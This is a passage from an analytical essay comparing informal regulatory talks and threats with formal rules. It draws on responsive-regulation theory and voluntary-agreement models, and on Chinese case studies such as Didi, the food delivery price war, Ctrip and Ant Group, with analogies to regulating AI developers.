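A promise to an official may last only as long as the official cares about it. *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (Bambauer, 2024) describes how the Biden administration eased its pressure on social media over Covid-19 as the pandemic faded in 2022. The platforms could then keep or abandon the measures they had adopted under pressure, with little fear of consequences.

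Meta, which owns Facebook, later changed course. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the government's pressure had been wrong. In January 2025 he announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers in the United States, which fitted the demands of the incoming administration. The public record doesn't show whether Meta was returning to its own preferences or giving in to new pressure. Either way, it abandoned its earlier policy as the officials who had pressed for it were leaving office.

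Formal measures can disappear too. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI early in his first year back in office. Executive orders are unusually easy to undo because a president can revoke them alone, while repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Officials can also leave a statute in place and stop enforcing it, much as Chinese regulators held back during the lenient years. But the statutory obligation remains, so a stricter official who takes over later can enforce it without having to extract a new promise from developers.

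## The case for talks backed by sanctions

Wu would let officials threaten firms in a new industry without making rules, while Brito would have them use public procedures. A third view is that talks work well as the first step of a sequence, if the later steps are real. The best-known version of this view is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They wanted to end a long quarrel between people who thought companies obey only out of fear and people who thought persuasion was enough.

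They took part of their answer from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or cheat. His regulator plays tit-for-tat, relying on persuasion until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and returning to persuasion if it reforms. A firm that cares only about profit and expects to deal with the regulator many times will usually find it cheaper to cooperate.

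Braithwaite had reached the same strategy by watching inspectors at work and interviewing managers, many of them in nursing homes. Some homes cut every corner they could. But even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive changes because the law required them or because the manager thought the residents would benefit. An inspector who treats these managers as crooks may lose their goodwill, but managers who cut corners will exploit an inspector who never punishes anyone.

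Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression, but if they are even roughly right, most firms that attend a talk will watch what happens to firms that ignore one.

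### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's responses by severity, and is drawn wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, an inspector starts with persuasion and sends a warning letter if that fails. Next come a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and the permanent loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up when the firm keeps refusing to correct the problem, but no higher than it must. It moves back down once the firm cooperates, because a firm that expects the same treatment whether or not it reforms has little reason to reform. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, applies the same rule about moving back down to tax authorities.

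Ayres and Braithwaite drew another pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, the government lets an industry regulate itself. If firms abuse this freedom, the government can make each of them write its own rules, which officials approve and, if necessary, enforce. The next level is ordinary regulation with punishment at officials' discretion, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment. A minister who called in all the frontier developers and mentioned a possible AI law would be using this pyramid.

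The middle steps exist because a very severe sanction can be a weak threat. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't use it over a minor breach, since neither politicians nor viewers would accept it, and the station knows this. A government that can only telephone an AI developer or ban its models has a similar problem.

Middle steps also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin in which a firm gains by holding out, because delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. If each refusal brings a larger penalty or more frequent inspections, waiting stops being profitable.

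On paper, the yuetan is the first step before escalating sanctions. Chinese officials seem to have skipped it for many of the websites they closed in 2025, perhaps because these were small illegal operations that officials did not think worth persuading.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected a taller pyramid to push more cases down to the bottom. Their evidence came from a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group of "benign big guns" that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Australia's central bank could take over commercial banks, but commentators described its method as "regulation by vice-regal suasion", which sounds much like window guidance. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that had grown too close to its industry would also use mild persuasion and punish nobody.

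### Where the sequence can fail

Some threats are bluffs. Keith Hawkins, whose research Ayres and Braithwaite describe, studied British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s. The inspectors could expect courts to impose only tiny fines, so they made prosecution sound inevitable and stressed the embarrassment of a court appearance. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would work for long in the United States, where firms go to court more readily. The FCC's defeat by Comcast suggests they were right.

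Tit-for-tat also does little in a single encounter. A profit-seeking firm that will never meet the regulator again can cheat while the regulator is still being friendly. This should be a smaller problem with frontier developers, which will keep meeting the same governments.

Punishment can make a firm less cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer who has misread the rules. When an auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops trying to understand the law and concentrates on winning. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tit-for-tat is more likely to succeed if regulators can narrow the gap between the law and the moral views of the people they regulate. Engineers who think a safety demand is pointless might respond to a fine by doing exactly what the text requires and volunteering nothing else.

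Brito's worry about arbitrary power applies here too, since an official who decides when to escalate can spare friends and pursue enemies. Ayres and Braithwaite accept the point. They want independent courts to hear appeals, the law to cap sanctions, and elected representatives to monitor the process. They also want public-interest groups to take part, so that regulators and firms can't settle matters privately. They name China as a country where regulators backed by the ruling party have committed serious abuses. The Chinese system of talks has the escalating sanctions they recommend, but few of the protections.

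It is hard to say how well the pyramid works in practice. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), part of a series of blog posts reviewing the research, warns that not every escalation is an application of the theory. A government that ignores an industry for years and then crushes it within months has escalated, but it has skipped the gradual steps in between. An earlier post, *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), quotes Braithwaite's view that the theory became influential because it reconciles evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. But a theory that accommodates every outcome is useful for prediction only if it also specifies when to expect each one.

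### When a firm will comply

Suppose a regulator asks a firm to change something, and the change would cost the firm C. The firm could agree in public and do nothing. Let d be the chance that the regulator detects this, q the chance that it then escalates, S the cost of the sanction to the firm, and R the value of good relations with the regulator. A firm that weighs only costs will make the change when

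C ≤ d × q × S + R

The numbers in the table are purely illustrative. The change costs 40 in every row, and R is zero.

| Situation | d | q | S | d × q × S | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can see the conduct | 1 | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | Makes the change |
| The conduct is mostly hidden | 0.3 | 0.2 | 500 | 30 | Complies in name only |
| Hidden, but escalation is more likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 500 | 75 | Makes the change |
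| Hidden, but inspection is better | 0.5 | 0.2 | 500 | 50 | Makes the change |
| Visible, but the only sanction is almost unusable | 1 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 25 | Refuses |

The same demand, backed by the same sanction, succeeds only when outsiders can see the result. A developer that has promised to delay a model is in the first row. One that has promised to report dangerous users to the police may well be in the second, and the government could change that by making a more convincing threat or inspecting the developer's records. The last row shows the television regulator's problem, where a sanction ten times as large produces a weaker threat.

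Good relations can replace some of the threat. If R were 10 in the second row, the right-hand side would rise from 30 to 40, just enough to make the firm comply. This may overstate the effect, because a firm that cheats without being noticed keeps both its money and the regulator's goodwill. R is more dependable where the conduct is visible. In those cases, it could be very large for a developer that sells to the government or needs its permission to export, and such a company might agree to a great deal without being threatened.

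The formula leaves out conscience, which evidently influenced managers in some of the nursing homes Braithwaite studied. Managers who think a change is right will behave as if C were lower. The formula also treats q as known, but firms can only guess it. The inspectors Hawkins studied relied on polluters guessing too high.

### What a firm will concede to avoid a law

The sanction behind a talk is often a law that doesn't exist yet. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled this for pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a requirement. If the firm sees a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cost it 100, refusing costs it 50 on average, so it won't accept an agreement that costs more than 50 unless it particularly dislikes risk. The agreement may therefore achieve less than the law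 would have.

An official may still be right to accept less protection than a law would require. Suppose a developer takes the cheapest precautions first, so that its cost rises with the square of the protection, and a law requiring 10 units at a cost of 100 has an even chance of passing. Waiting for the legislature then yields 5 units on average and costs the developer 50 on average. Spending 50 for certain would buy about 7 units, so any deal between 5 and 7 units leaves both sides better off than waiting. Where they settle in that range depends on who bargains better. If the chance of a law rises to 90 per cent, the range moves up to between 9 and about 9.5 units.

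In the 1997 working-paper version of *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that the agreement generally leads to less pollution when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, but this isn't guaranteed, and firms have every reason to aim lower. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (2019), Suijs and Wielhouwer find in a model of financial reporting that firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules volunteer more information, but mostly only enough to prevent the rules.

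A law requires someone to introduce a bill and the legislature to pass it. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a bill and a 25 per cent chance that the bill passes, the chance of a law is only 20 per cent. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) examines uncertainty at both stages and finds that greater uncertainty can lead firms to do either more or less voluntarily. This complicates the common view, which *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) attributes to several scholars, that voluntary schemes work best with a strong threat behind them. However, in laboratory experiments on water pollution, the severity of the threat did prove critical, as did the participants' chance to communicate with one another (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*).

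Communication is valuable because a threat against a whole industry encourages free-riding. If four AI developers hold back a dangerous capability and so persuade legislators to drop a bill, the fifth escapes the bill too and can sell the capability. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, were somewhat more hopeful. In their model, the government threatens an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target, and some firms still have reason to join the scheme even though others stay out. That may be enough to control total emissions, but it is less reassuring if a single developer can do most of the damage.

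A firm may sign a voluntary agreement only to delay legislation. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that almost no voluntary environmental agreement is legally binding, so the only way to punish a firm that breaks one is to start legislating. By then the firm has gained time. In Glachant's model, a firm complies only if doing so costs no more than the future law plus the lobbying against it, discounted for the delay. Suppose the law would cost 100, the lobbying 20 and compliance 60. A patient firm that values next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's compares 60 with 96 and complies. An impatient firm that values it at 40 per cent compares 60 with 48 and signs only to postpone the law. A developer racing its rivals to release the next model may be closer to the impatient firm.

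Glachant concludes that such an agreement never reaches the ideal level of protection but sometimes does better than the law, because firms also lobby to weaken laws. A strict law is both a better alternative to the agreement and a harsher punishment for breaking it. Supporters of formal rules could reasonably cite this as support for their position.

Guy Halfteck studied ten American cases in which legislators threatened firms or other bodies with a law. His *Legislative Threats* (2006) lists several things that can make such a threat credible. Legislators may have committed themselves in advance or have a reputation for following through. They may also be angry, and an angry legislator might press on with a bill even when dropping it would be easier.

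Like Wu, Halfteck thought threats suit a fast-changing industry better than ordinary law does, but Halfteck's 2006 draft still opposed them. A legislator who gets results by threat needs no majority, avoids a presidential veto and leaves judges no statute to review. Halfteck judged that the long-run damage from bypassing these checks always outweighs the benefit. The draft proposes replacing threats with laws that specify an outcome, take effect only after a delay and can lapse under stated conditions. Firms would still have time to find their own solution, but the legislature would already have voted for the sanction, and its terms would be public. The passages that Álvarez Ugarte quotes from the 2008 version are much more favorable to threats.

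### What each view predicts

The three views differ most clearly about the following situations.

| Situation | Informal pressure | Formal rules | Talks backed by sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction is likely to follow the talk | Firms often change anyway, especially in new industries | Firms offer gestures | Firms offer gestures, unless the change is cheap or goodwill is valuable |
| The conduct is hard to see | Talks bring out information that officials lack | Firms hide what they can until a rule makes them report it | Firms comply in name only until officials can inspect |
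| Officials turn to other matters | The change lasts, or another talk renews it | Promises lapse but legal duties hold | Both fade as enforcement becomes less likely |
| A published rule arrives | It adds little and soon goes out of date | Conduct improves across the industry | Conduct improves where officials enforce the rule |

The most useful evidence would come from comparing similar talks backed by different threats. If firms respond in much the same way whether or not officials can punish them, Wu's supporters are right and the ladder of sanctions is unnecessary. A published rule that nobody enforces would distinguish between the other two views. If firms obey it anyway, publication and legal duty influence them in ways the decision model leaves out.

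Real cases are harder to interpret, partly because officials escalate against firms that resist. Harsh sanctions will therefore often accompany bad conduct, even if the sanctions work. When a firm gives in at once, outsiders never learn what would have happened if it had resisted. They can see more when the authorities go beyond talking, as they did with Ant and the ride-hailing company Didi.

The third view is also the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because whenever a talk fails, the view's supporters can decide afterwards that the threat must not have been credible. A fair test has to judge the threat by what the firm knew at the time, such as the officials' legal powers and what they did to the last company that refused.

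## Do summoned platforms change, and does the change last?

Liu and Fan's study of ride-hailing is the closest thing to a controlled test of the yuetan. They followed the same companies before and after a talk, and compared some of them with companies that officials had not summoned. The evidence on the food delivery, ticketing and travel platforms that Chinese regulators summoned in 2025 and 2026 comes from company accounts, official statements and later penalties. It is less rigorous but shows more about what the companies did.

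### Ride-hailing after an inspection and a talk

In 2018 drivers on Didi's carpool service killed two passengers, one in Zhengzhou and one in Yueqing. Officials had already held talks with ride-hailing companies, and Liu and Fan see the killings as a sign that the talks had failed. Within a month of the second death, officials from several ministries inspected the companies at their offices from 5 to 15 September. They ordered corrections, imposed penalties and temporarily suspended some services. On 11 November 2019 the authorities called companies to a much milder meeting, which they described as a reminder about safety.

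To compare the two, Liu and Fan collected 940,316 Weibo posts about ride-hailing from 2018 to 2020. They removed news reports, duplicates and irrelevant material, which left 163,931. They labelled 8,000 posts by hand and used them to train a program that estimates how likely a post is to be positive, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program sorted 84.8 per cent of posts correctly. Didi averaged 0.398 over the three years, while most of its rivals scored above 0.5.

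Liu and Fan then used a method called interrupted time series, which fits one line to the scores before an event and another to the scores after it:

score = a + b × month + J × after + s × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, a is the starting level, and b is the monthly trend before the event. J is the immediate jump, and s is the change in the monthly trend. A lasting effect would have a positive J and an s that isn't negative, because a negative s would shrink the effect over time. Each event's monthly series covers 22 months.

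| Posts about Didi | Jump after the inspection | Jump after the talk | Change in trend after the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only, monthly | 0.293 | 0.247 | Down 0.040 a month |
| All topics, monthly | 0.178 | 0.217 | Not significant |
| All topics, daily | 0.090 | 0.137 | Not significant |

At first sight the talk did well. In posts on all topics, the jump after the talk was larger than the jump after the inspection, even though the inspection was far more severe. (The 0.178 needs some caution, because the paper prints margins of error beside it that belong to the daily data.)

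The improvement in the sentiment of safety posts did not last. At a decline of 0.040 a month, the jump of 0.247 would take about six months to disappear, leaving sentiment where the earlier trend would have put it. By December 2020 the fitted score was roughly 0.3, well below the 0.54 of the month before the talk. But the estimate of the decline is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from a decline that erases the gain in little more than three months to almost no decline at all. China's first Covid-19 lockdowns also began less than three months after the talk, and they changed how people travelled and what they worried about in a shared car.

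The Didi figures have no comparison group either, because Liu and Fan judged Didi too different from its rivals. They did find comparisons for four smaller services: Dida, Meituan, Shouqi and Caocao. Of these, only Dida's score rose significantly after the talk, and it did not rise significantly more than the scores of companies that officials had not summoned. With so few months of data, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the only evidence that the talk itself changed anything is Didi's own before-and-after figures.

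After the inspection, all four services improved sharply, by between 0.29 and 0.35, but the companies that officials had not inspected improved by at least as much. Liu and Fan interpret this as spillover, meaning that the other companies behaved better because they feared an inspection too. An event that affected all the companies would produce the same pattern. The inspection began just after a killing that had outraged the country, and public anger would probably have cooled over the following months whatever the inspectors did. Evidence that the uninspected companies had tightened their checks on drivers, for example, would favour spillover, but Weibo posts can't provide it.

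Sentiment is also only a rough guide to safety, and it responds to business decisions as well. Almost 16 per cent of the posts were about Didi bringing back a suspended service. Assaults and accidents per million rides would be a better measure of safety.

Even a clear effect of the 2019 talk would not prove that talks work without sanctions. Ministries had occupied the companies' offices 14 months earlier, so the companies had good reason to think officials might return. Liu and Fan recommend using talks and inspections together. They suspect that companies find it easier to hide information during a talk than during an inspection, and the decision model in the previous section would also predict this.

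### The food delivery price war

The three food delivery platforms that regulators summoned in May 2025 were in a price war. JD.com, mainly an online retailer, had entered the business in February with heavy discounts. Meituan and Alibaba, which owns Ele.me, fought back. Daily orders rose from 80 or 90 million to more than 200 million, according to 东方财富网's *烧掉1000亿元却没有赢家 外卖补贴大战迎来监管终局* (2026), which republished a Shanghai news site's account.

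The demands at the first talk were very general. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, officials told the companies to obey the laws on e-commerce, unfair competition and food safety, strengthen internal management and compete according to the rules. These demands did not specify how large a coupon could be. In July the market regulator, SAMR, met the same three companies again and asked for "rational competition", according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026).

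The price war continued. In one restaurant order that became notorious that same month, the customer paid 0.01 yuan on a bill of 42.9 yuan. The restaurant paid for 27.9 yuan of the discount and the platform for 14.99, according to the newspaper 北京商报 in *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026). From July to September Meituan spent 33.8 billion yuan on sales and marketing and made a net loss of 18.6 billion. Between April and December the three companies' marketing costs rose by a total of 156.8 billion yuan (more than $20 billion), according to the state broadcaster CCTV in *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026).

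That total includes the six weeks before the first talk. Estimates of the cost of the war vary, and the sources count different things over different periods. 东方财富网 puts the subsidies at 80 to 100 billion yuan, while the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 puts the whole war at more than 200 billion in *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期* (2026). But by any of these measures, the companies kept spending heavily after officials had twice told them to behave.

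Promises were easier to get. In September 2025 a SAMR spokesperson said that the summoned platforms had made pledges and that SAMR would scrutinize subsidies more closely (MLex, *China's SAMR vows tighter scrutiny of food delivery platforms over subsidy practices*, 2025). In December the regulator published a voluntary national standard on platform fees, aggressive sales tactics and the treatment of couriers. The major platforms immediately said they would adopt it (Cheng, *New rules for food delivery sector*, 2025).

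About a month later, on 9 January 2026, China's top competition body opened a formal investigation of the whole industry under the Anti-Monopoly Law. In its announcement, which the web portal 网易 reproduced in *美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖,集体表态* (2026), it criticized competition through subsidies, low prices and control of customer traffic. Officials have an incentive to claim that their own talks succeeded, so when they report eight months after the first talk that the problem is still serious, their assessment deserves more weight than the companies' pledges.

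The companies ignored a request to curb subsidies that were losing them money. In 2025 Meituan lost 23.4 billion yuan, JD.com's new businesses lost 46.6 billion and Alibaba's rapid-delivery business lost 87 billion. All three would have been better off if they had all complied, but any company that complied alone would have lost customers to its rivals. A joint meeting should be an unusually good way to solve this problem, since each company hears the others agree. Coupons are also easy to see, so rivals and officials would soon have noticed cheating. But the talks set no public limit on subsidies and named no penalty for exceeding one, so the companies had no clear idea of what would happen if they cheated.

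SAMR supplied much of this detail on 17 June 2026, when it published ten draft rules. Xinhua's *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为* (2026) reports that SAMR's investigation had found that the platforms used their financial strength to seize market share and dragged merchants into subsidy campaigns. The draft would ban long-term, large-scale subsidies that restrict competition or disrupt the market. *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars* (Xu, 2026) explains that platforms could not sell below cost, force merchants to take part or make them bear the expense, and would have to publish information before and after each campaign.

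The disclosure rule would address a problem that outsiders could not easily see, since customers saw a discount but not who had paid for it. In March 2026 Beijing's market regulator revealed that one campaign required a merchant to contribute 6 yuan for the platform to add as little as 1. CCTV describes another case in which a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18. A company could therefore have lowered its own subsidies, as officials wanted, by pushing more of the cost onto merchants.

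All three companies welcomed the draft on the day it appeared. They were probably sincere, because a rule that also bound their rivals would let them stop spending. A company can trust a rule to restrain its competitors more than it can trust their promises, which is an advantage of formal rules that has little to do with courts or public comment.

The war did cool, but the draft was not the only cause. In the third quarter of 2026, Meituan spent 27.0 billion yuan on marketing, a fifth less than a year earlier, and made a net profit of 2.1 billion yuan. But it had already returned to profit in the second quarter, most of which came before the draft appeared. In *美团想起来自己是开公司的了* (2026), the business writer Wang Zhiyuan attributes the change both to platforms learning that many of the orders they bought lost money and to officials setting limits at the same time. JD.com and Alibaba were also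 reducing their losses.

The timing fits a response to the January investigation better than a response to the previous summer's talks. It also fits companies cutting spending because they couldn't sustain their losses. By late 2025, Meituan had 50 per cent of orders in a JPMorgan survey, Alibaba 42 and JD.com 8, so no company was close to driving out the others. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need internal budgets from early 2026 showing whether managers cut spending before or after the investigation began.

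It is too early to call the change lasting. Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, said the industry had reached a turning point, citing larger orders, fewer very cheap ones and more rational subsidies, according to 凤凰网财经's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏* (2026). But Wang Zhiyuan, writing in late November, still calls the subsidy rules a draft and warns that Meituan's profits would suffer again if a competitor resumed handing out coupons.

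Some of the rivalry may also have shifted from price cuts to smears, as Chinese official media alleged in June 2026. *Dishing the dirt* (Feng, 2026) reports an allegation that Meituan had paid merchants to expose a rival's irregularities, and says Meituan faced similar complaints itself. If the allegations are true, one kind of unwelcome competition has partly replaced another.

The price war also benefited customers, at least for a while. Wang Zhiyuan estimates that a lunch that used to cost 8 or 9 yuan may now cost more than 10. Restaurants that no longer sell at a loss are presumably better off, and customers may get larger portions, since many restaurants had cut quality to pay for the discounts. The fall in marketing spending is therefore clearer evidence that the platforms changed their conduct than that harm fell.

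### Train tickets and hotel rooms

In February 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned 12 platforms that sell train tickets, including Ctrip, Meituan, Tongcheng, Qunar, Fliggy and Gaotie Manager. Many sold "speed-up packages" that supposedly improved a customer's chance of getting a seat on a busy train. Officials told the platforms to stop suggesting that customers could buy priority, to correct misleading promotions and to display prices clearly, according to TechNode. The officials also promised stronger enforcement.

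On 11 June SAMR, the internet regulator and the railway authorities summoned seven ticketing platforms to a national meeting. Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026) reports that the authorities' complaints included fake acceleration fees. Six of the seven platforms had been on Beijing's list four months earlier (Ctrip is the Chinese brand of Trip.com).

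Some of the June complaints were apparently new, including complaints that platforms steered passengers towards mismatched routes and collected personal information improperly. A platform might have removed its worst packages in February and offended in another way by June. But acceleration fees came up at both meetings, so the first evidently did not end the practice across the industry.

Anyone can open an app and see whether it offers to speed up a booking, so hidden conduct, one of the decision model's reasons for nominal compliance, is a weak explanation here. A low expected penalty is more plausible. A second meeting matters little to a platform that earns money from such fees every day, and the June talk was held by higher-ranking regulators but was no more severe. Supporters of informal pressure could reply that the national talk brought in the railway and data regulators, whose combined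 powers Beijing's market regulator lacked. That would be a good reason to expect more from the second talk, but supporters who argue this also concede that the authority behind a talk matters.

The hotel cases provide a fuller sequence. After the talks in Guizhou and Zhengzhou, and Zhengzhou's rectification order of September 2025, SAMR's national investigation of Ctrip ended in July 2026 with a penalty of 5.18 billion yuan, made up of 3.52 billion in fines and 1.66 billion in confiscated illegal gains.

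SAMR found that Ctrip had held more than half of the online hotel booking market since 2020 and had abused its position by using search rankings to push some hotels into exclusive deals and by making others guarantee the lowest price online. Software adjusted the hotels' prices, and Ctrip could demote or remove hotels that didn't cooperate. Chun-Kit Ng notes in ProMarket that local authorities had already identified the same practices. According to an association of guesthouse owners in Yunnan province, Ctrip denied any monopolistic conduct and blamed "cognitive discrepancies", meaning that the owners had misunderstood its rules.

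Ng concludes that the local talks failed because Ctrip did not take local regulators seriously, and that companies can use a talk as an easy way to delay. This is probably right, but there is less public evidence for it than Ng's conclusion suggests. A penalty for conduct going back to 2020 does not show how much of that conduct continued after September 2025. The strongest evidence for Ng's conclusion is that SAMR thought it necessary to open a case only four months after the Zhengzhou order.

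The order was a formal legal instrument, but it doesn't seem to have worked much better than the talk that preceded it, so the contrast between talks and formal measures isn't simple. A city regulator faced a company that dominated a national market, and Ng argues that local authorities lack the resources and power to make such a company comply. The Guizhou and Zhengzhou talks also took place outside the national system of escalating steps, so Ctrip may have thought that no further step would follow automatically.

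The size of the penalty indicates roughly how likely punishment had to be to deter the company. If the practices earned 1.66 billion yuan and the eventual cost was 5.18 billion, they would be profitable on average if the chance of punishment was below 32 per cent. A company that had seen regulators leave the same conduct alone for five years could reasonably have put the chance lower. By the time of the talks, it had also earned most of the money already, and stopping would not have protected it from a penalty for earlier years unless officials offered leniency for prompt correction. Officials who summon a company over old violations may therefore need to offer an incentive to stop as well as threaten a penalty.

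Ng wants clearer triggers for escalation, independent audits of companies' corrections, and public deadlines. Clearer triggers would make a sanction more likely once officials find a breach, audits would make officials more likely to find one, and public deadlines would let merchants and reporters see when a company is late.

In September 2026, two months after the Trip.com penalty, SAMR's Beijing branch opened investigations into four more businesses over suspected unfair competition in hotel and travel bookings. China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026) names them as Tongcheng, Tujia and units of Meituan and Alibaba, and says all four were cooperating. Meituan and Tongcheng had both attended the Guizhou talk a year before. The regulator has announced only suspicions, which may concern conduct from before the talk. If they concern later conduct,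 neither the talk nor the example of a rival's record penalty was enough to prevent it.

These cases probably make talks look less effective than they are. Reporters and researchers hear about a talk again when officials have to repeat it or open a case, but not when the company quietly corrects the problem. On 23 September 2025, for instance, SAMR summoned the freight platform Huolala and told it to comply with the anti-monopoly law, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). Outsiders would see no further action if Huolala complied at once, but they would see the same if SAMR lost interest. The well-known cases can show that talks sometimes fail against large companies with a great deal to lose, but not how often.

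The record on formal penalties has the same gap. CMS's *China regulatory update* reports that in April 2026 SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for failing to check food sellers' licences, and separately fined the companies' legal representatives 19.7 million yuan. The regulator also ordered the platforms to correct the violations. Only later inspections could show whether unlicensed kitchens disappeared from the apps.

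### Repeat summonses over content

The internet regulator, the CAC, has been summoning companies that publish other people's writing for more than a decade, some of them more than once. It summoned Sina and Netease in early 2015 and again in November 2018. In September 2025 it took action against Sina's microblogging service Weibo, along with the video app Kuaishou and the social network Xiaohongshu. A week later it summoned Toutiao, the news platform owned by ByteDance, and UCWeb, Alibaba's browser company.

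The complaints in 2025 were mostly about lists of trending topics. The CAC said Toutiao had let harmful content onto its list, and UCWeb had let unofficial sources fill its list with "extremely sensitive and malicious" cases, some involving cyberbullying and children's privacy. Toutiao welcomed the action and promised to set up a task force. The day before, the regulator had begun a two-month campaign against posts that stir up hostile or violent feelings.

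The demands changed between summonses, so a repeat summons does not necessarily mean the earlier one failed. In 2018 the target was accounts that spread rumours or "vulgar" material, and in 2025 it was the mood of the trending lists. Sina may have removed the accounts it was told to remove in 2018 and still have displeased the regulator in 2025 over something else. Compliance is also harder to sustain for a social network than for a hotel platform, which can cancel an exclusive contract once. A social network has to make decisions about new posts every hour, and even a conscientious one will sometimes miss what officials wanted it to catch.

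The CAC announced penalties along with the summonses, including "strict disciplinary actions against responsible personnel". If the trending lists became tamer afterwards, an outsider could not tell whether the meeting, the discipline or the wider campaign was responsible. A researcher could test whether the change lasted by recording the lists every day and checking whether the unwanted topics returned after the two months ended. Even a lasting change would not show that the public benefited, because some of the hidden topics were probably things people needed to know.

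Repeated talks may be a reasonable way to handle this kind of demand if officials see them as ongoing work for both sides rather than a permanent fix. An AI developer that promises to stop its model from giving dangerous answers is closer to Toutiao than to Ctrip, because users keep finding new ways to ask for them.

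## Does the talk or the threat behind it move firms? Fintech and Didi

Four Chinese financial regulators summoned the leaders of Ant Group on 2 November 2020, three days before the company was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in the world's largest share offering to date. Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay and two consumer lending services, Huabei and Jiebei. It had much less freedom to carry on as before than a food delivery platform, which can keep issuing coupons right after a talk.

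Officials can easily withhold the licences and listings that financial companies need. Because this sanction is also severe, the decision model predicts that the companies will comply. It is harder to tell how much of their compliance is due to the talk.

### Ant's three talks

The regulators called in Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, along with its chairman and chief executive, according to China Banking News. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, Fortune (2020) reported. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gave two grounds, the summons itself and a change in the regulation of financial technology. On 5 November Ant and its underwriters halted the $35 billion share sale and began refunding investors.

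Although a yuetan is not a penalty, this one helped justify a formal decision that hurt Ant far more than most fines could. A company about to list has to tell investors about anything that might change its value, including a summons from four regulators. Ant had only one day to respond before the sanction was imposed, so we can't tell from its case what a talk alone would have achieved.

The pressure on Ant's lending also predated the talk. State-owned banks largely funded the loans Ant arranged, so Ant bore little of the risk of default. In an interview with The Wire China, Angela Zhang says that the central bank had been tightening its oversight since 2018 and had issued drafts on digital finance in the summer of 2020. A notice that September limited what small online lenders could borrow. A lender with 1 billion yuan of its own could borrow up to 1 billion from banks and shareholders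 and raise up to 4 billion by selling bonds and similar securities.

On the day of the summons, regulators also published stricter draft rules for online lending. The lending platform 360 DigiTech describes both measures in its annual report for 2021. The rules were still in draft when the report came out in 2022, but the platform had already raised the capital of its own lending unit to 5 billion yuan. A company may prepare for a likely rule even if nobody summons it.

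The regulators met Ant again on 26 December. They accused it of weak governance, defying compliance requirements, excluding rivals and harming consumers, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. They told it to "return to its origins in payment services" and to produce a plan and a timetable.

By the third talk, on 12 April 2021, the demands were more precise. Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021), a translation of the central bank's statement, lists five parts of the plan. Ant would cut the "improper" connection between Alipay and its lending services, and collect only the personal data it needed. It would apply to become a financial holding company, which would bring all its financial businesses under supervision. The plan also covered Ant's borrowing and governance, and required the company to shrink Yu'e Bao, its large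 money-market fund.

Defenders of talks say this is how a talk should work. Ant had set up a team, discussed the measures with regulators and helped turn vague criticism into a plan. But TechNode (2021) pointed out that outsiders knew the plan only from two very brief statements. The analyst Chen Long told the Financial Times that the need for another meeting suggested the central bank was not fully satisfied. The regulators may instead have called the meeting to approve the plan.

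Ant closed Xianghubao, its mutual-aid platform, in 2021, and Ma gave up control of the company in early 2023. On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). They also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, which it had already done.

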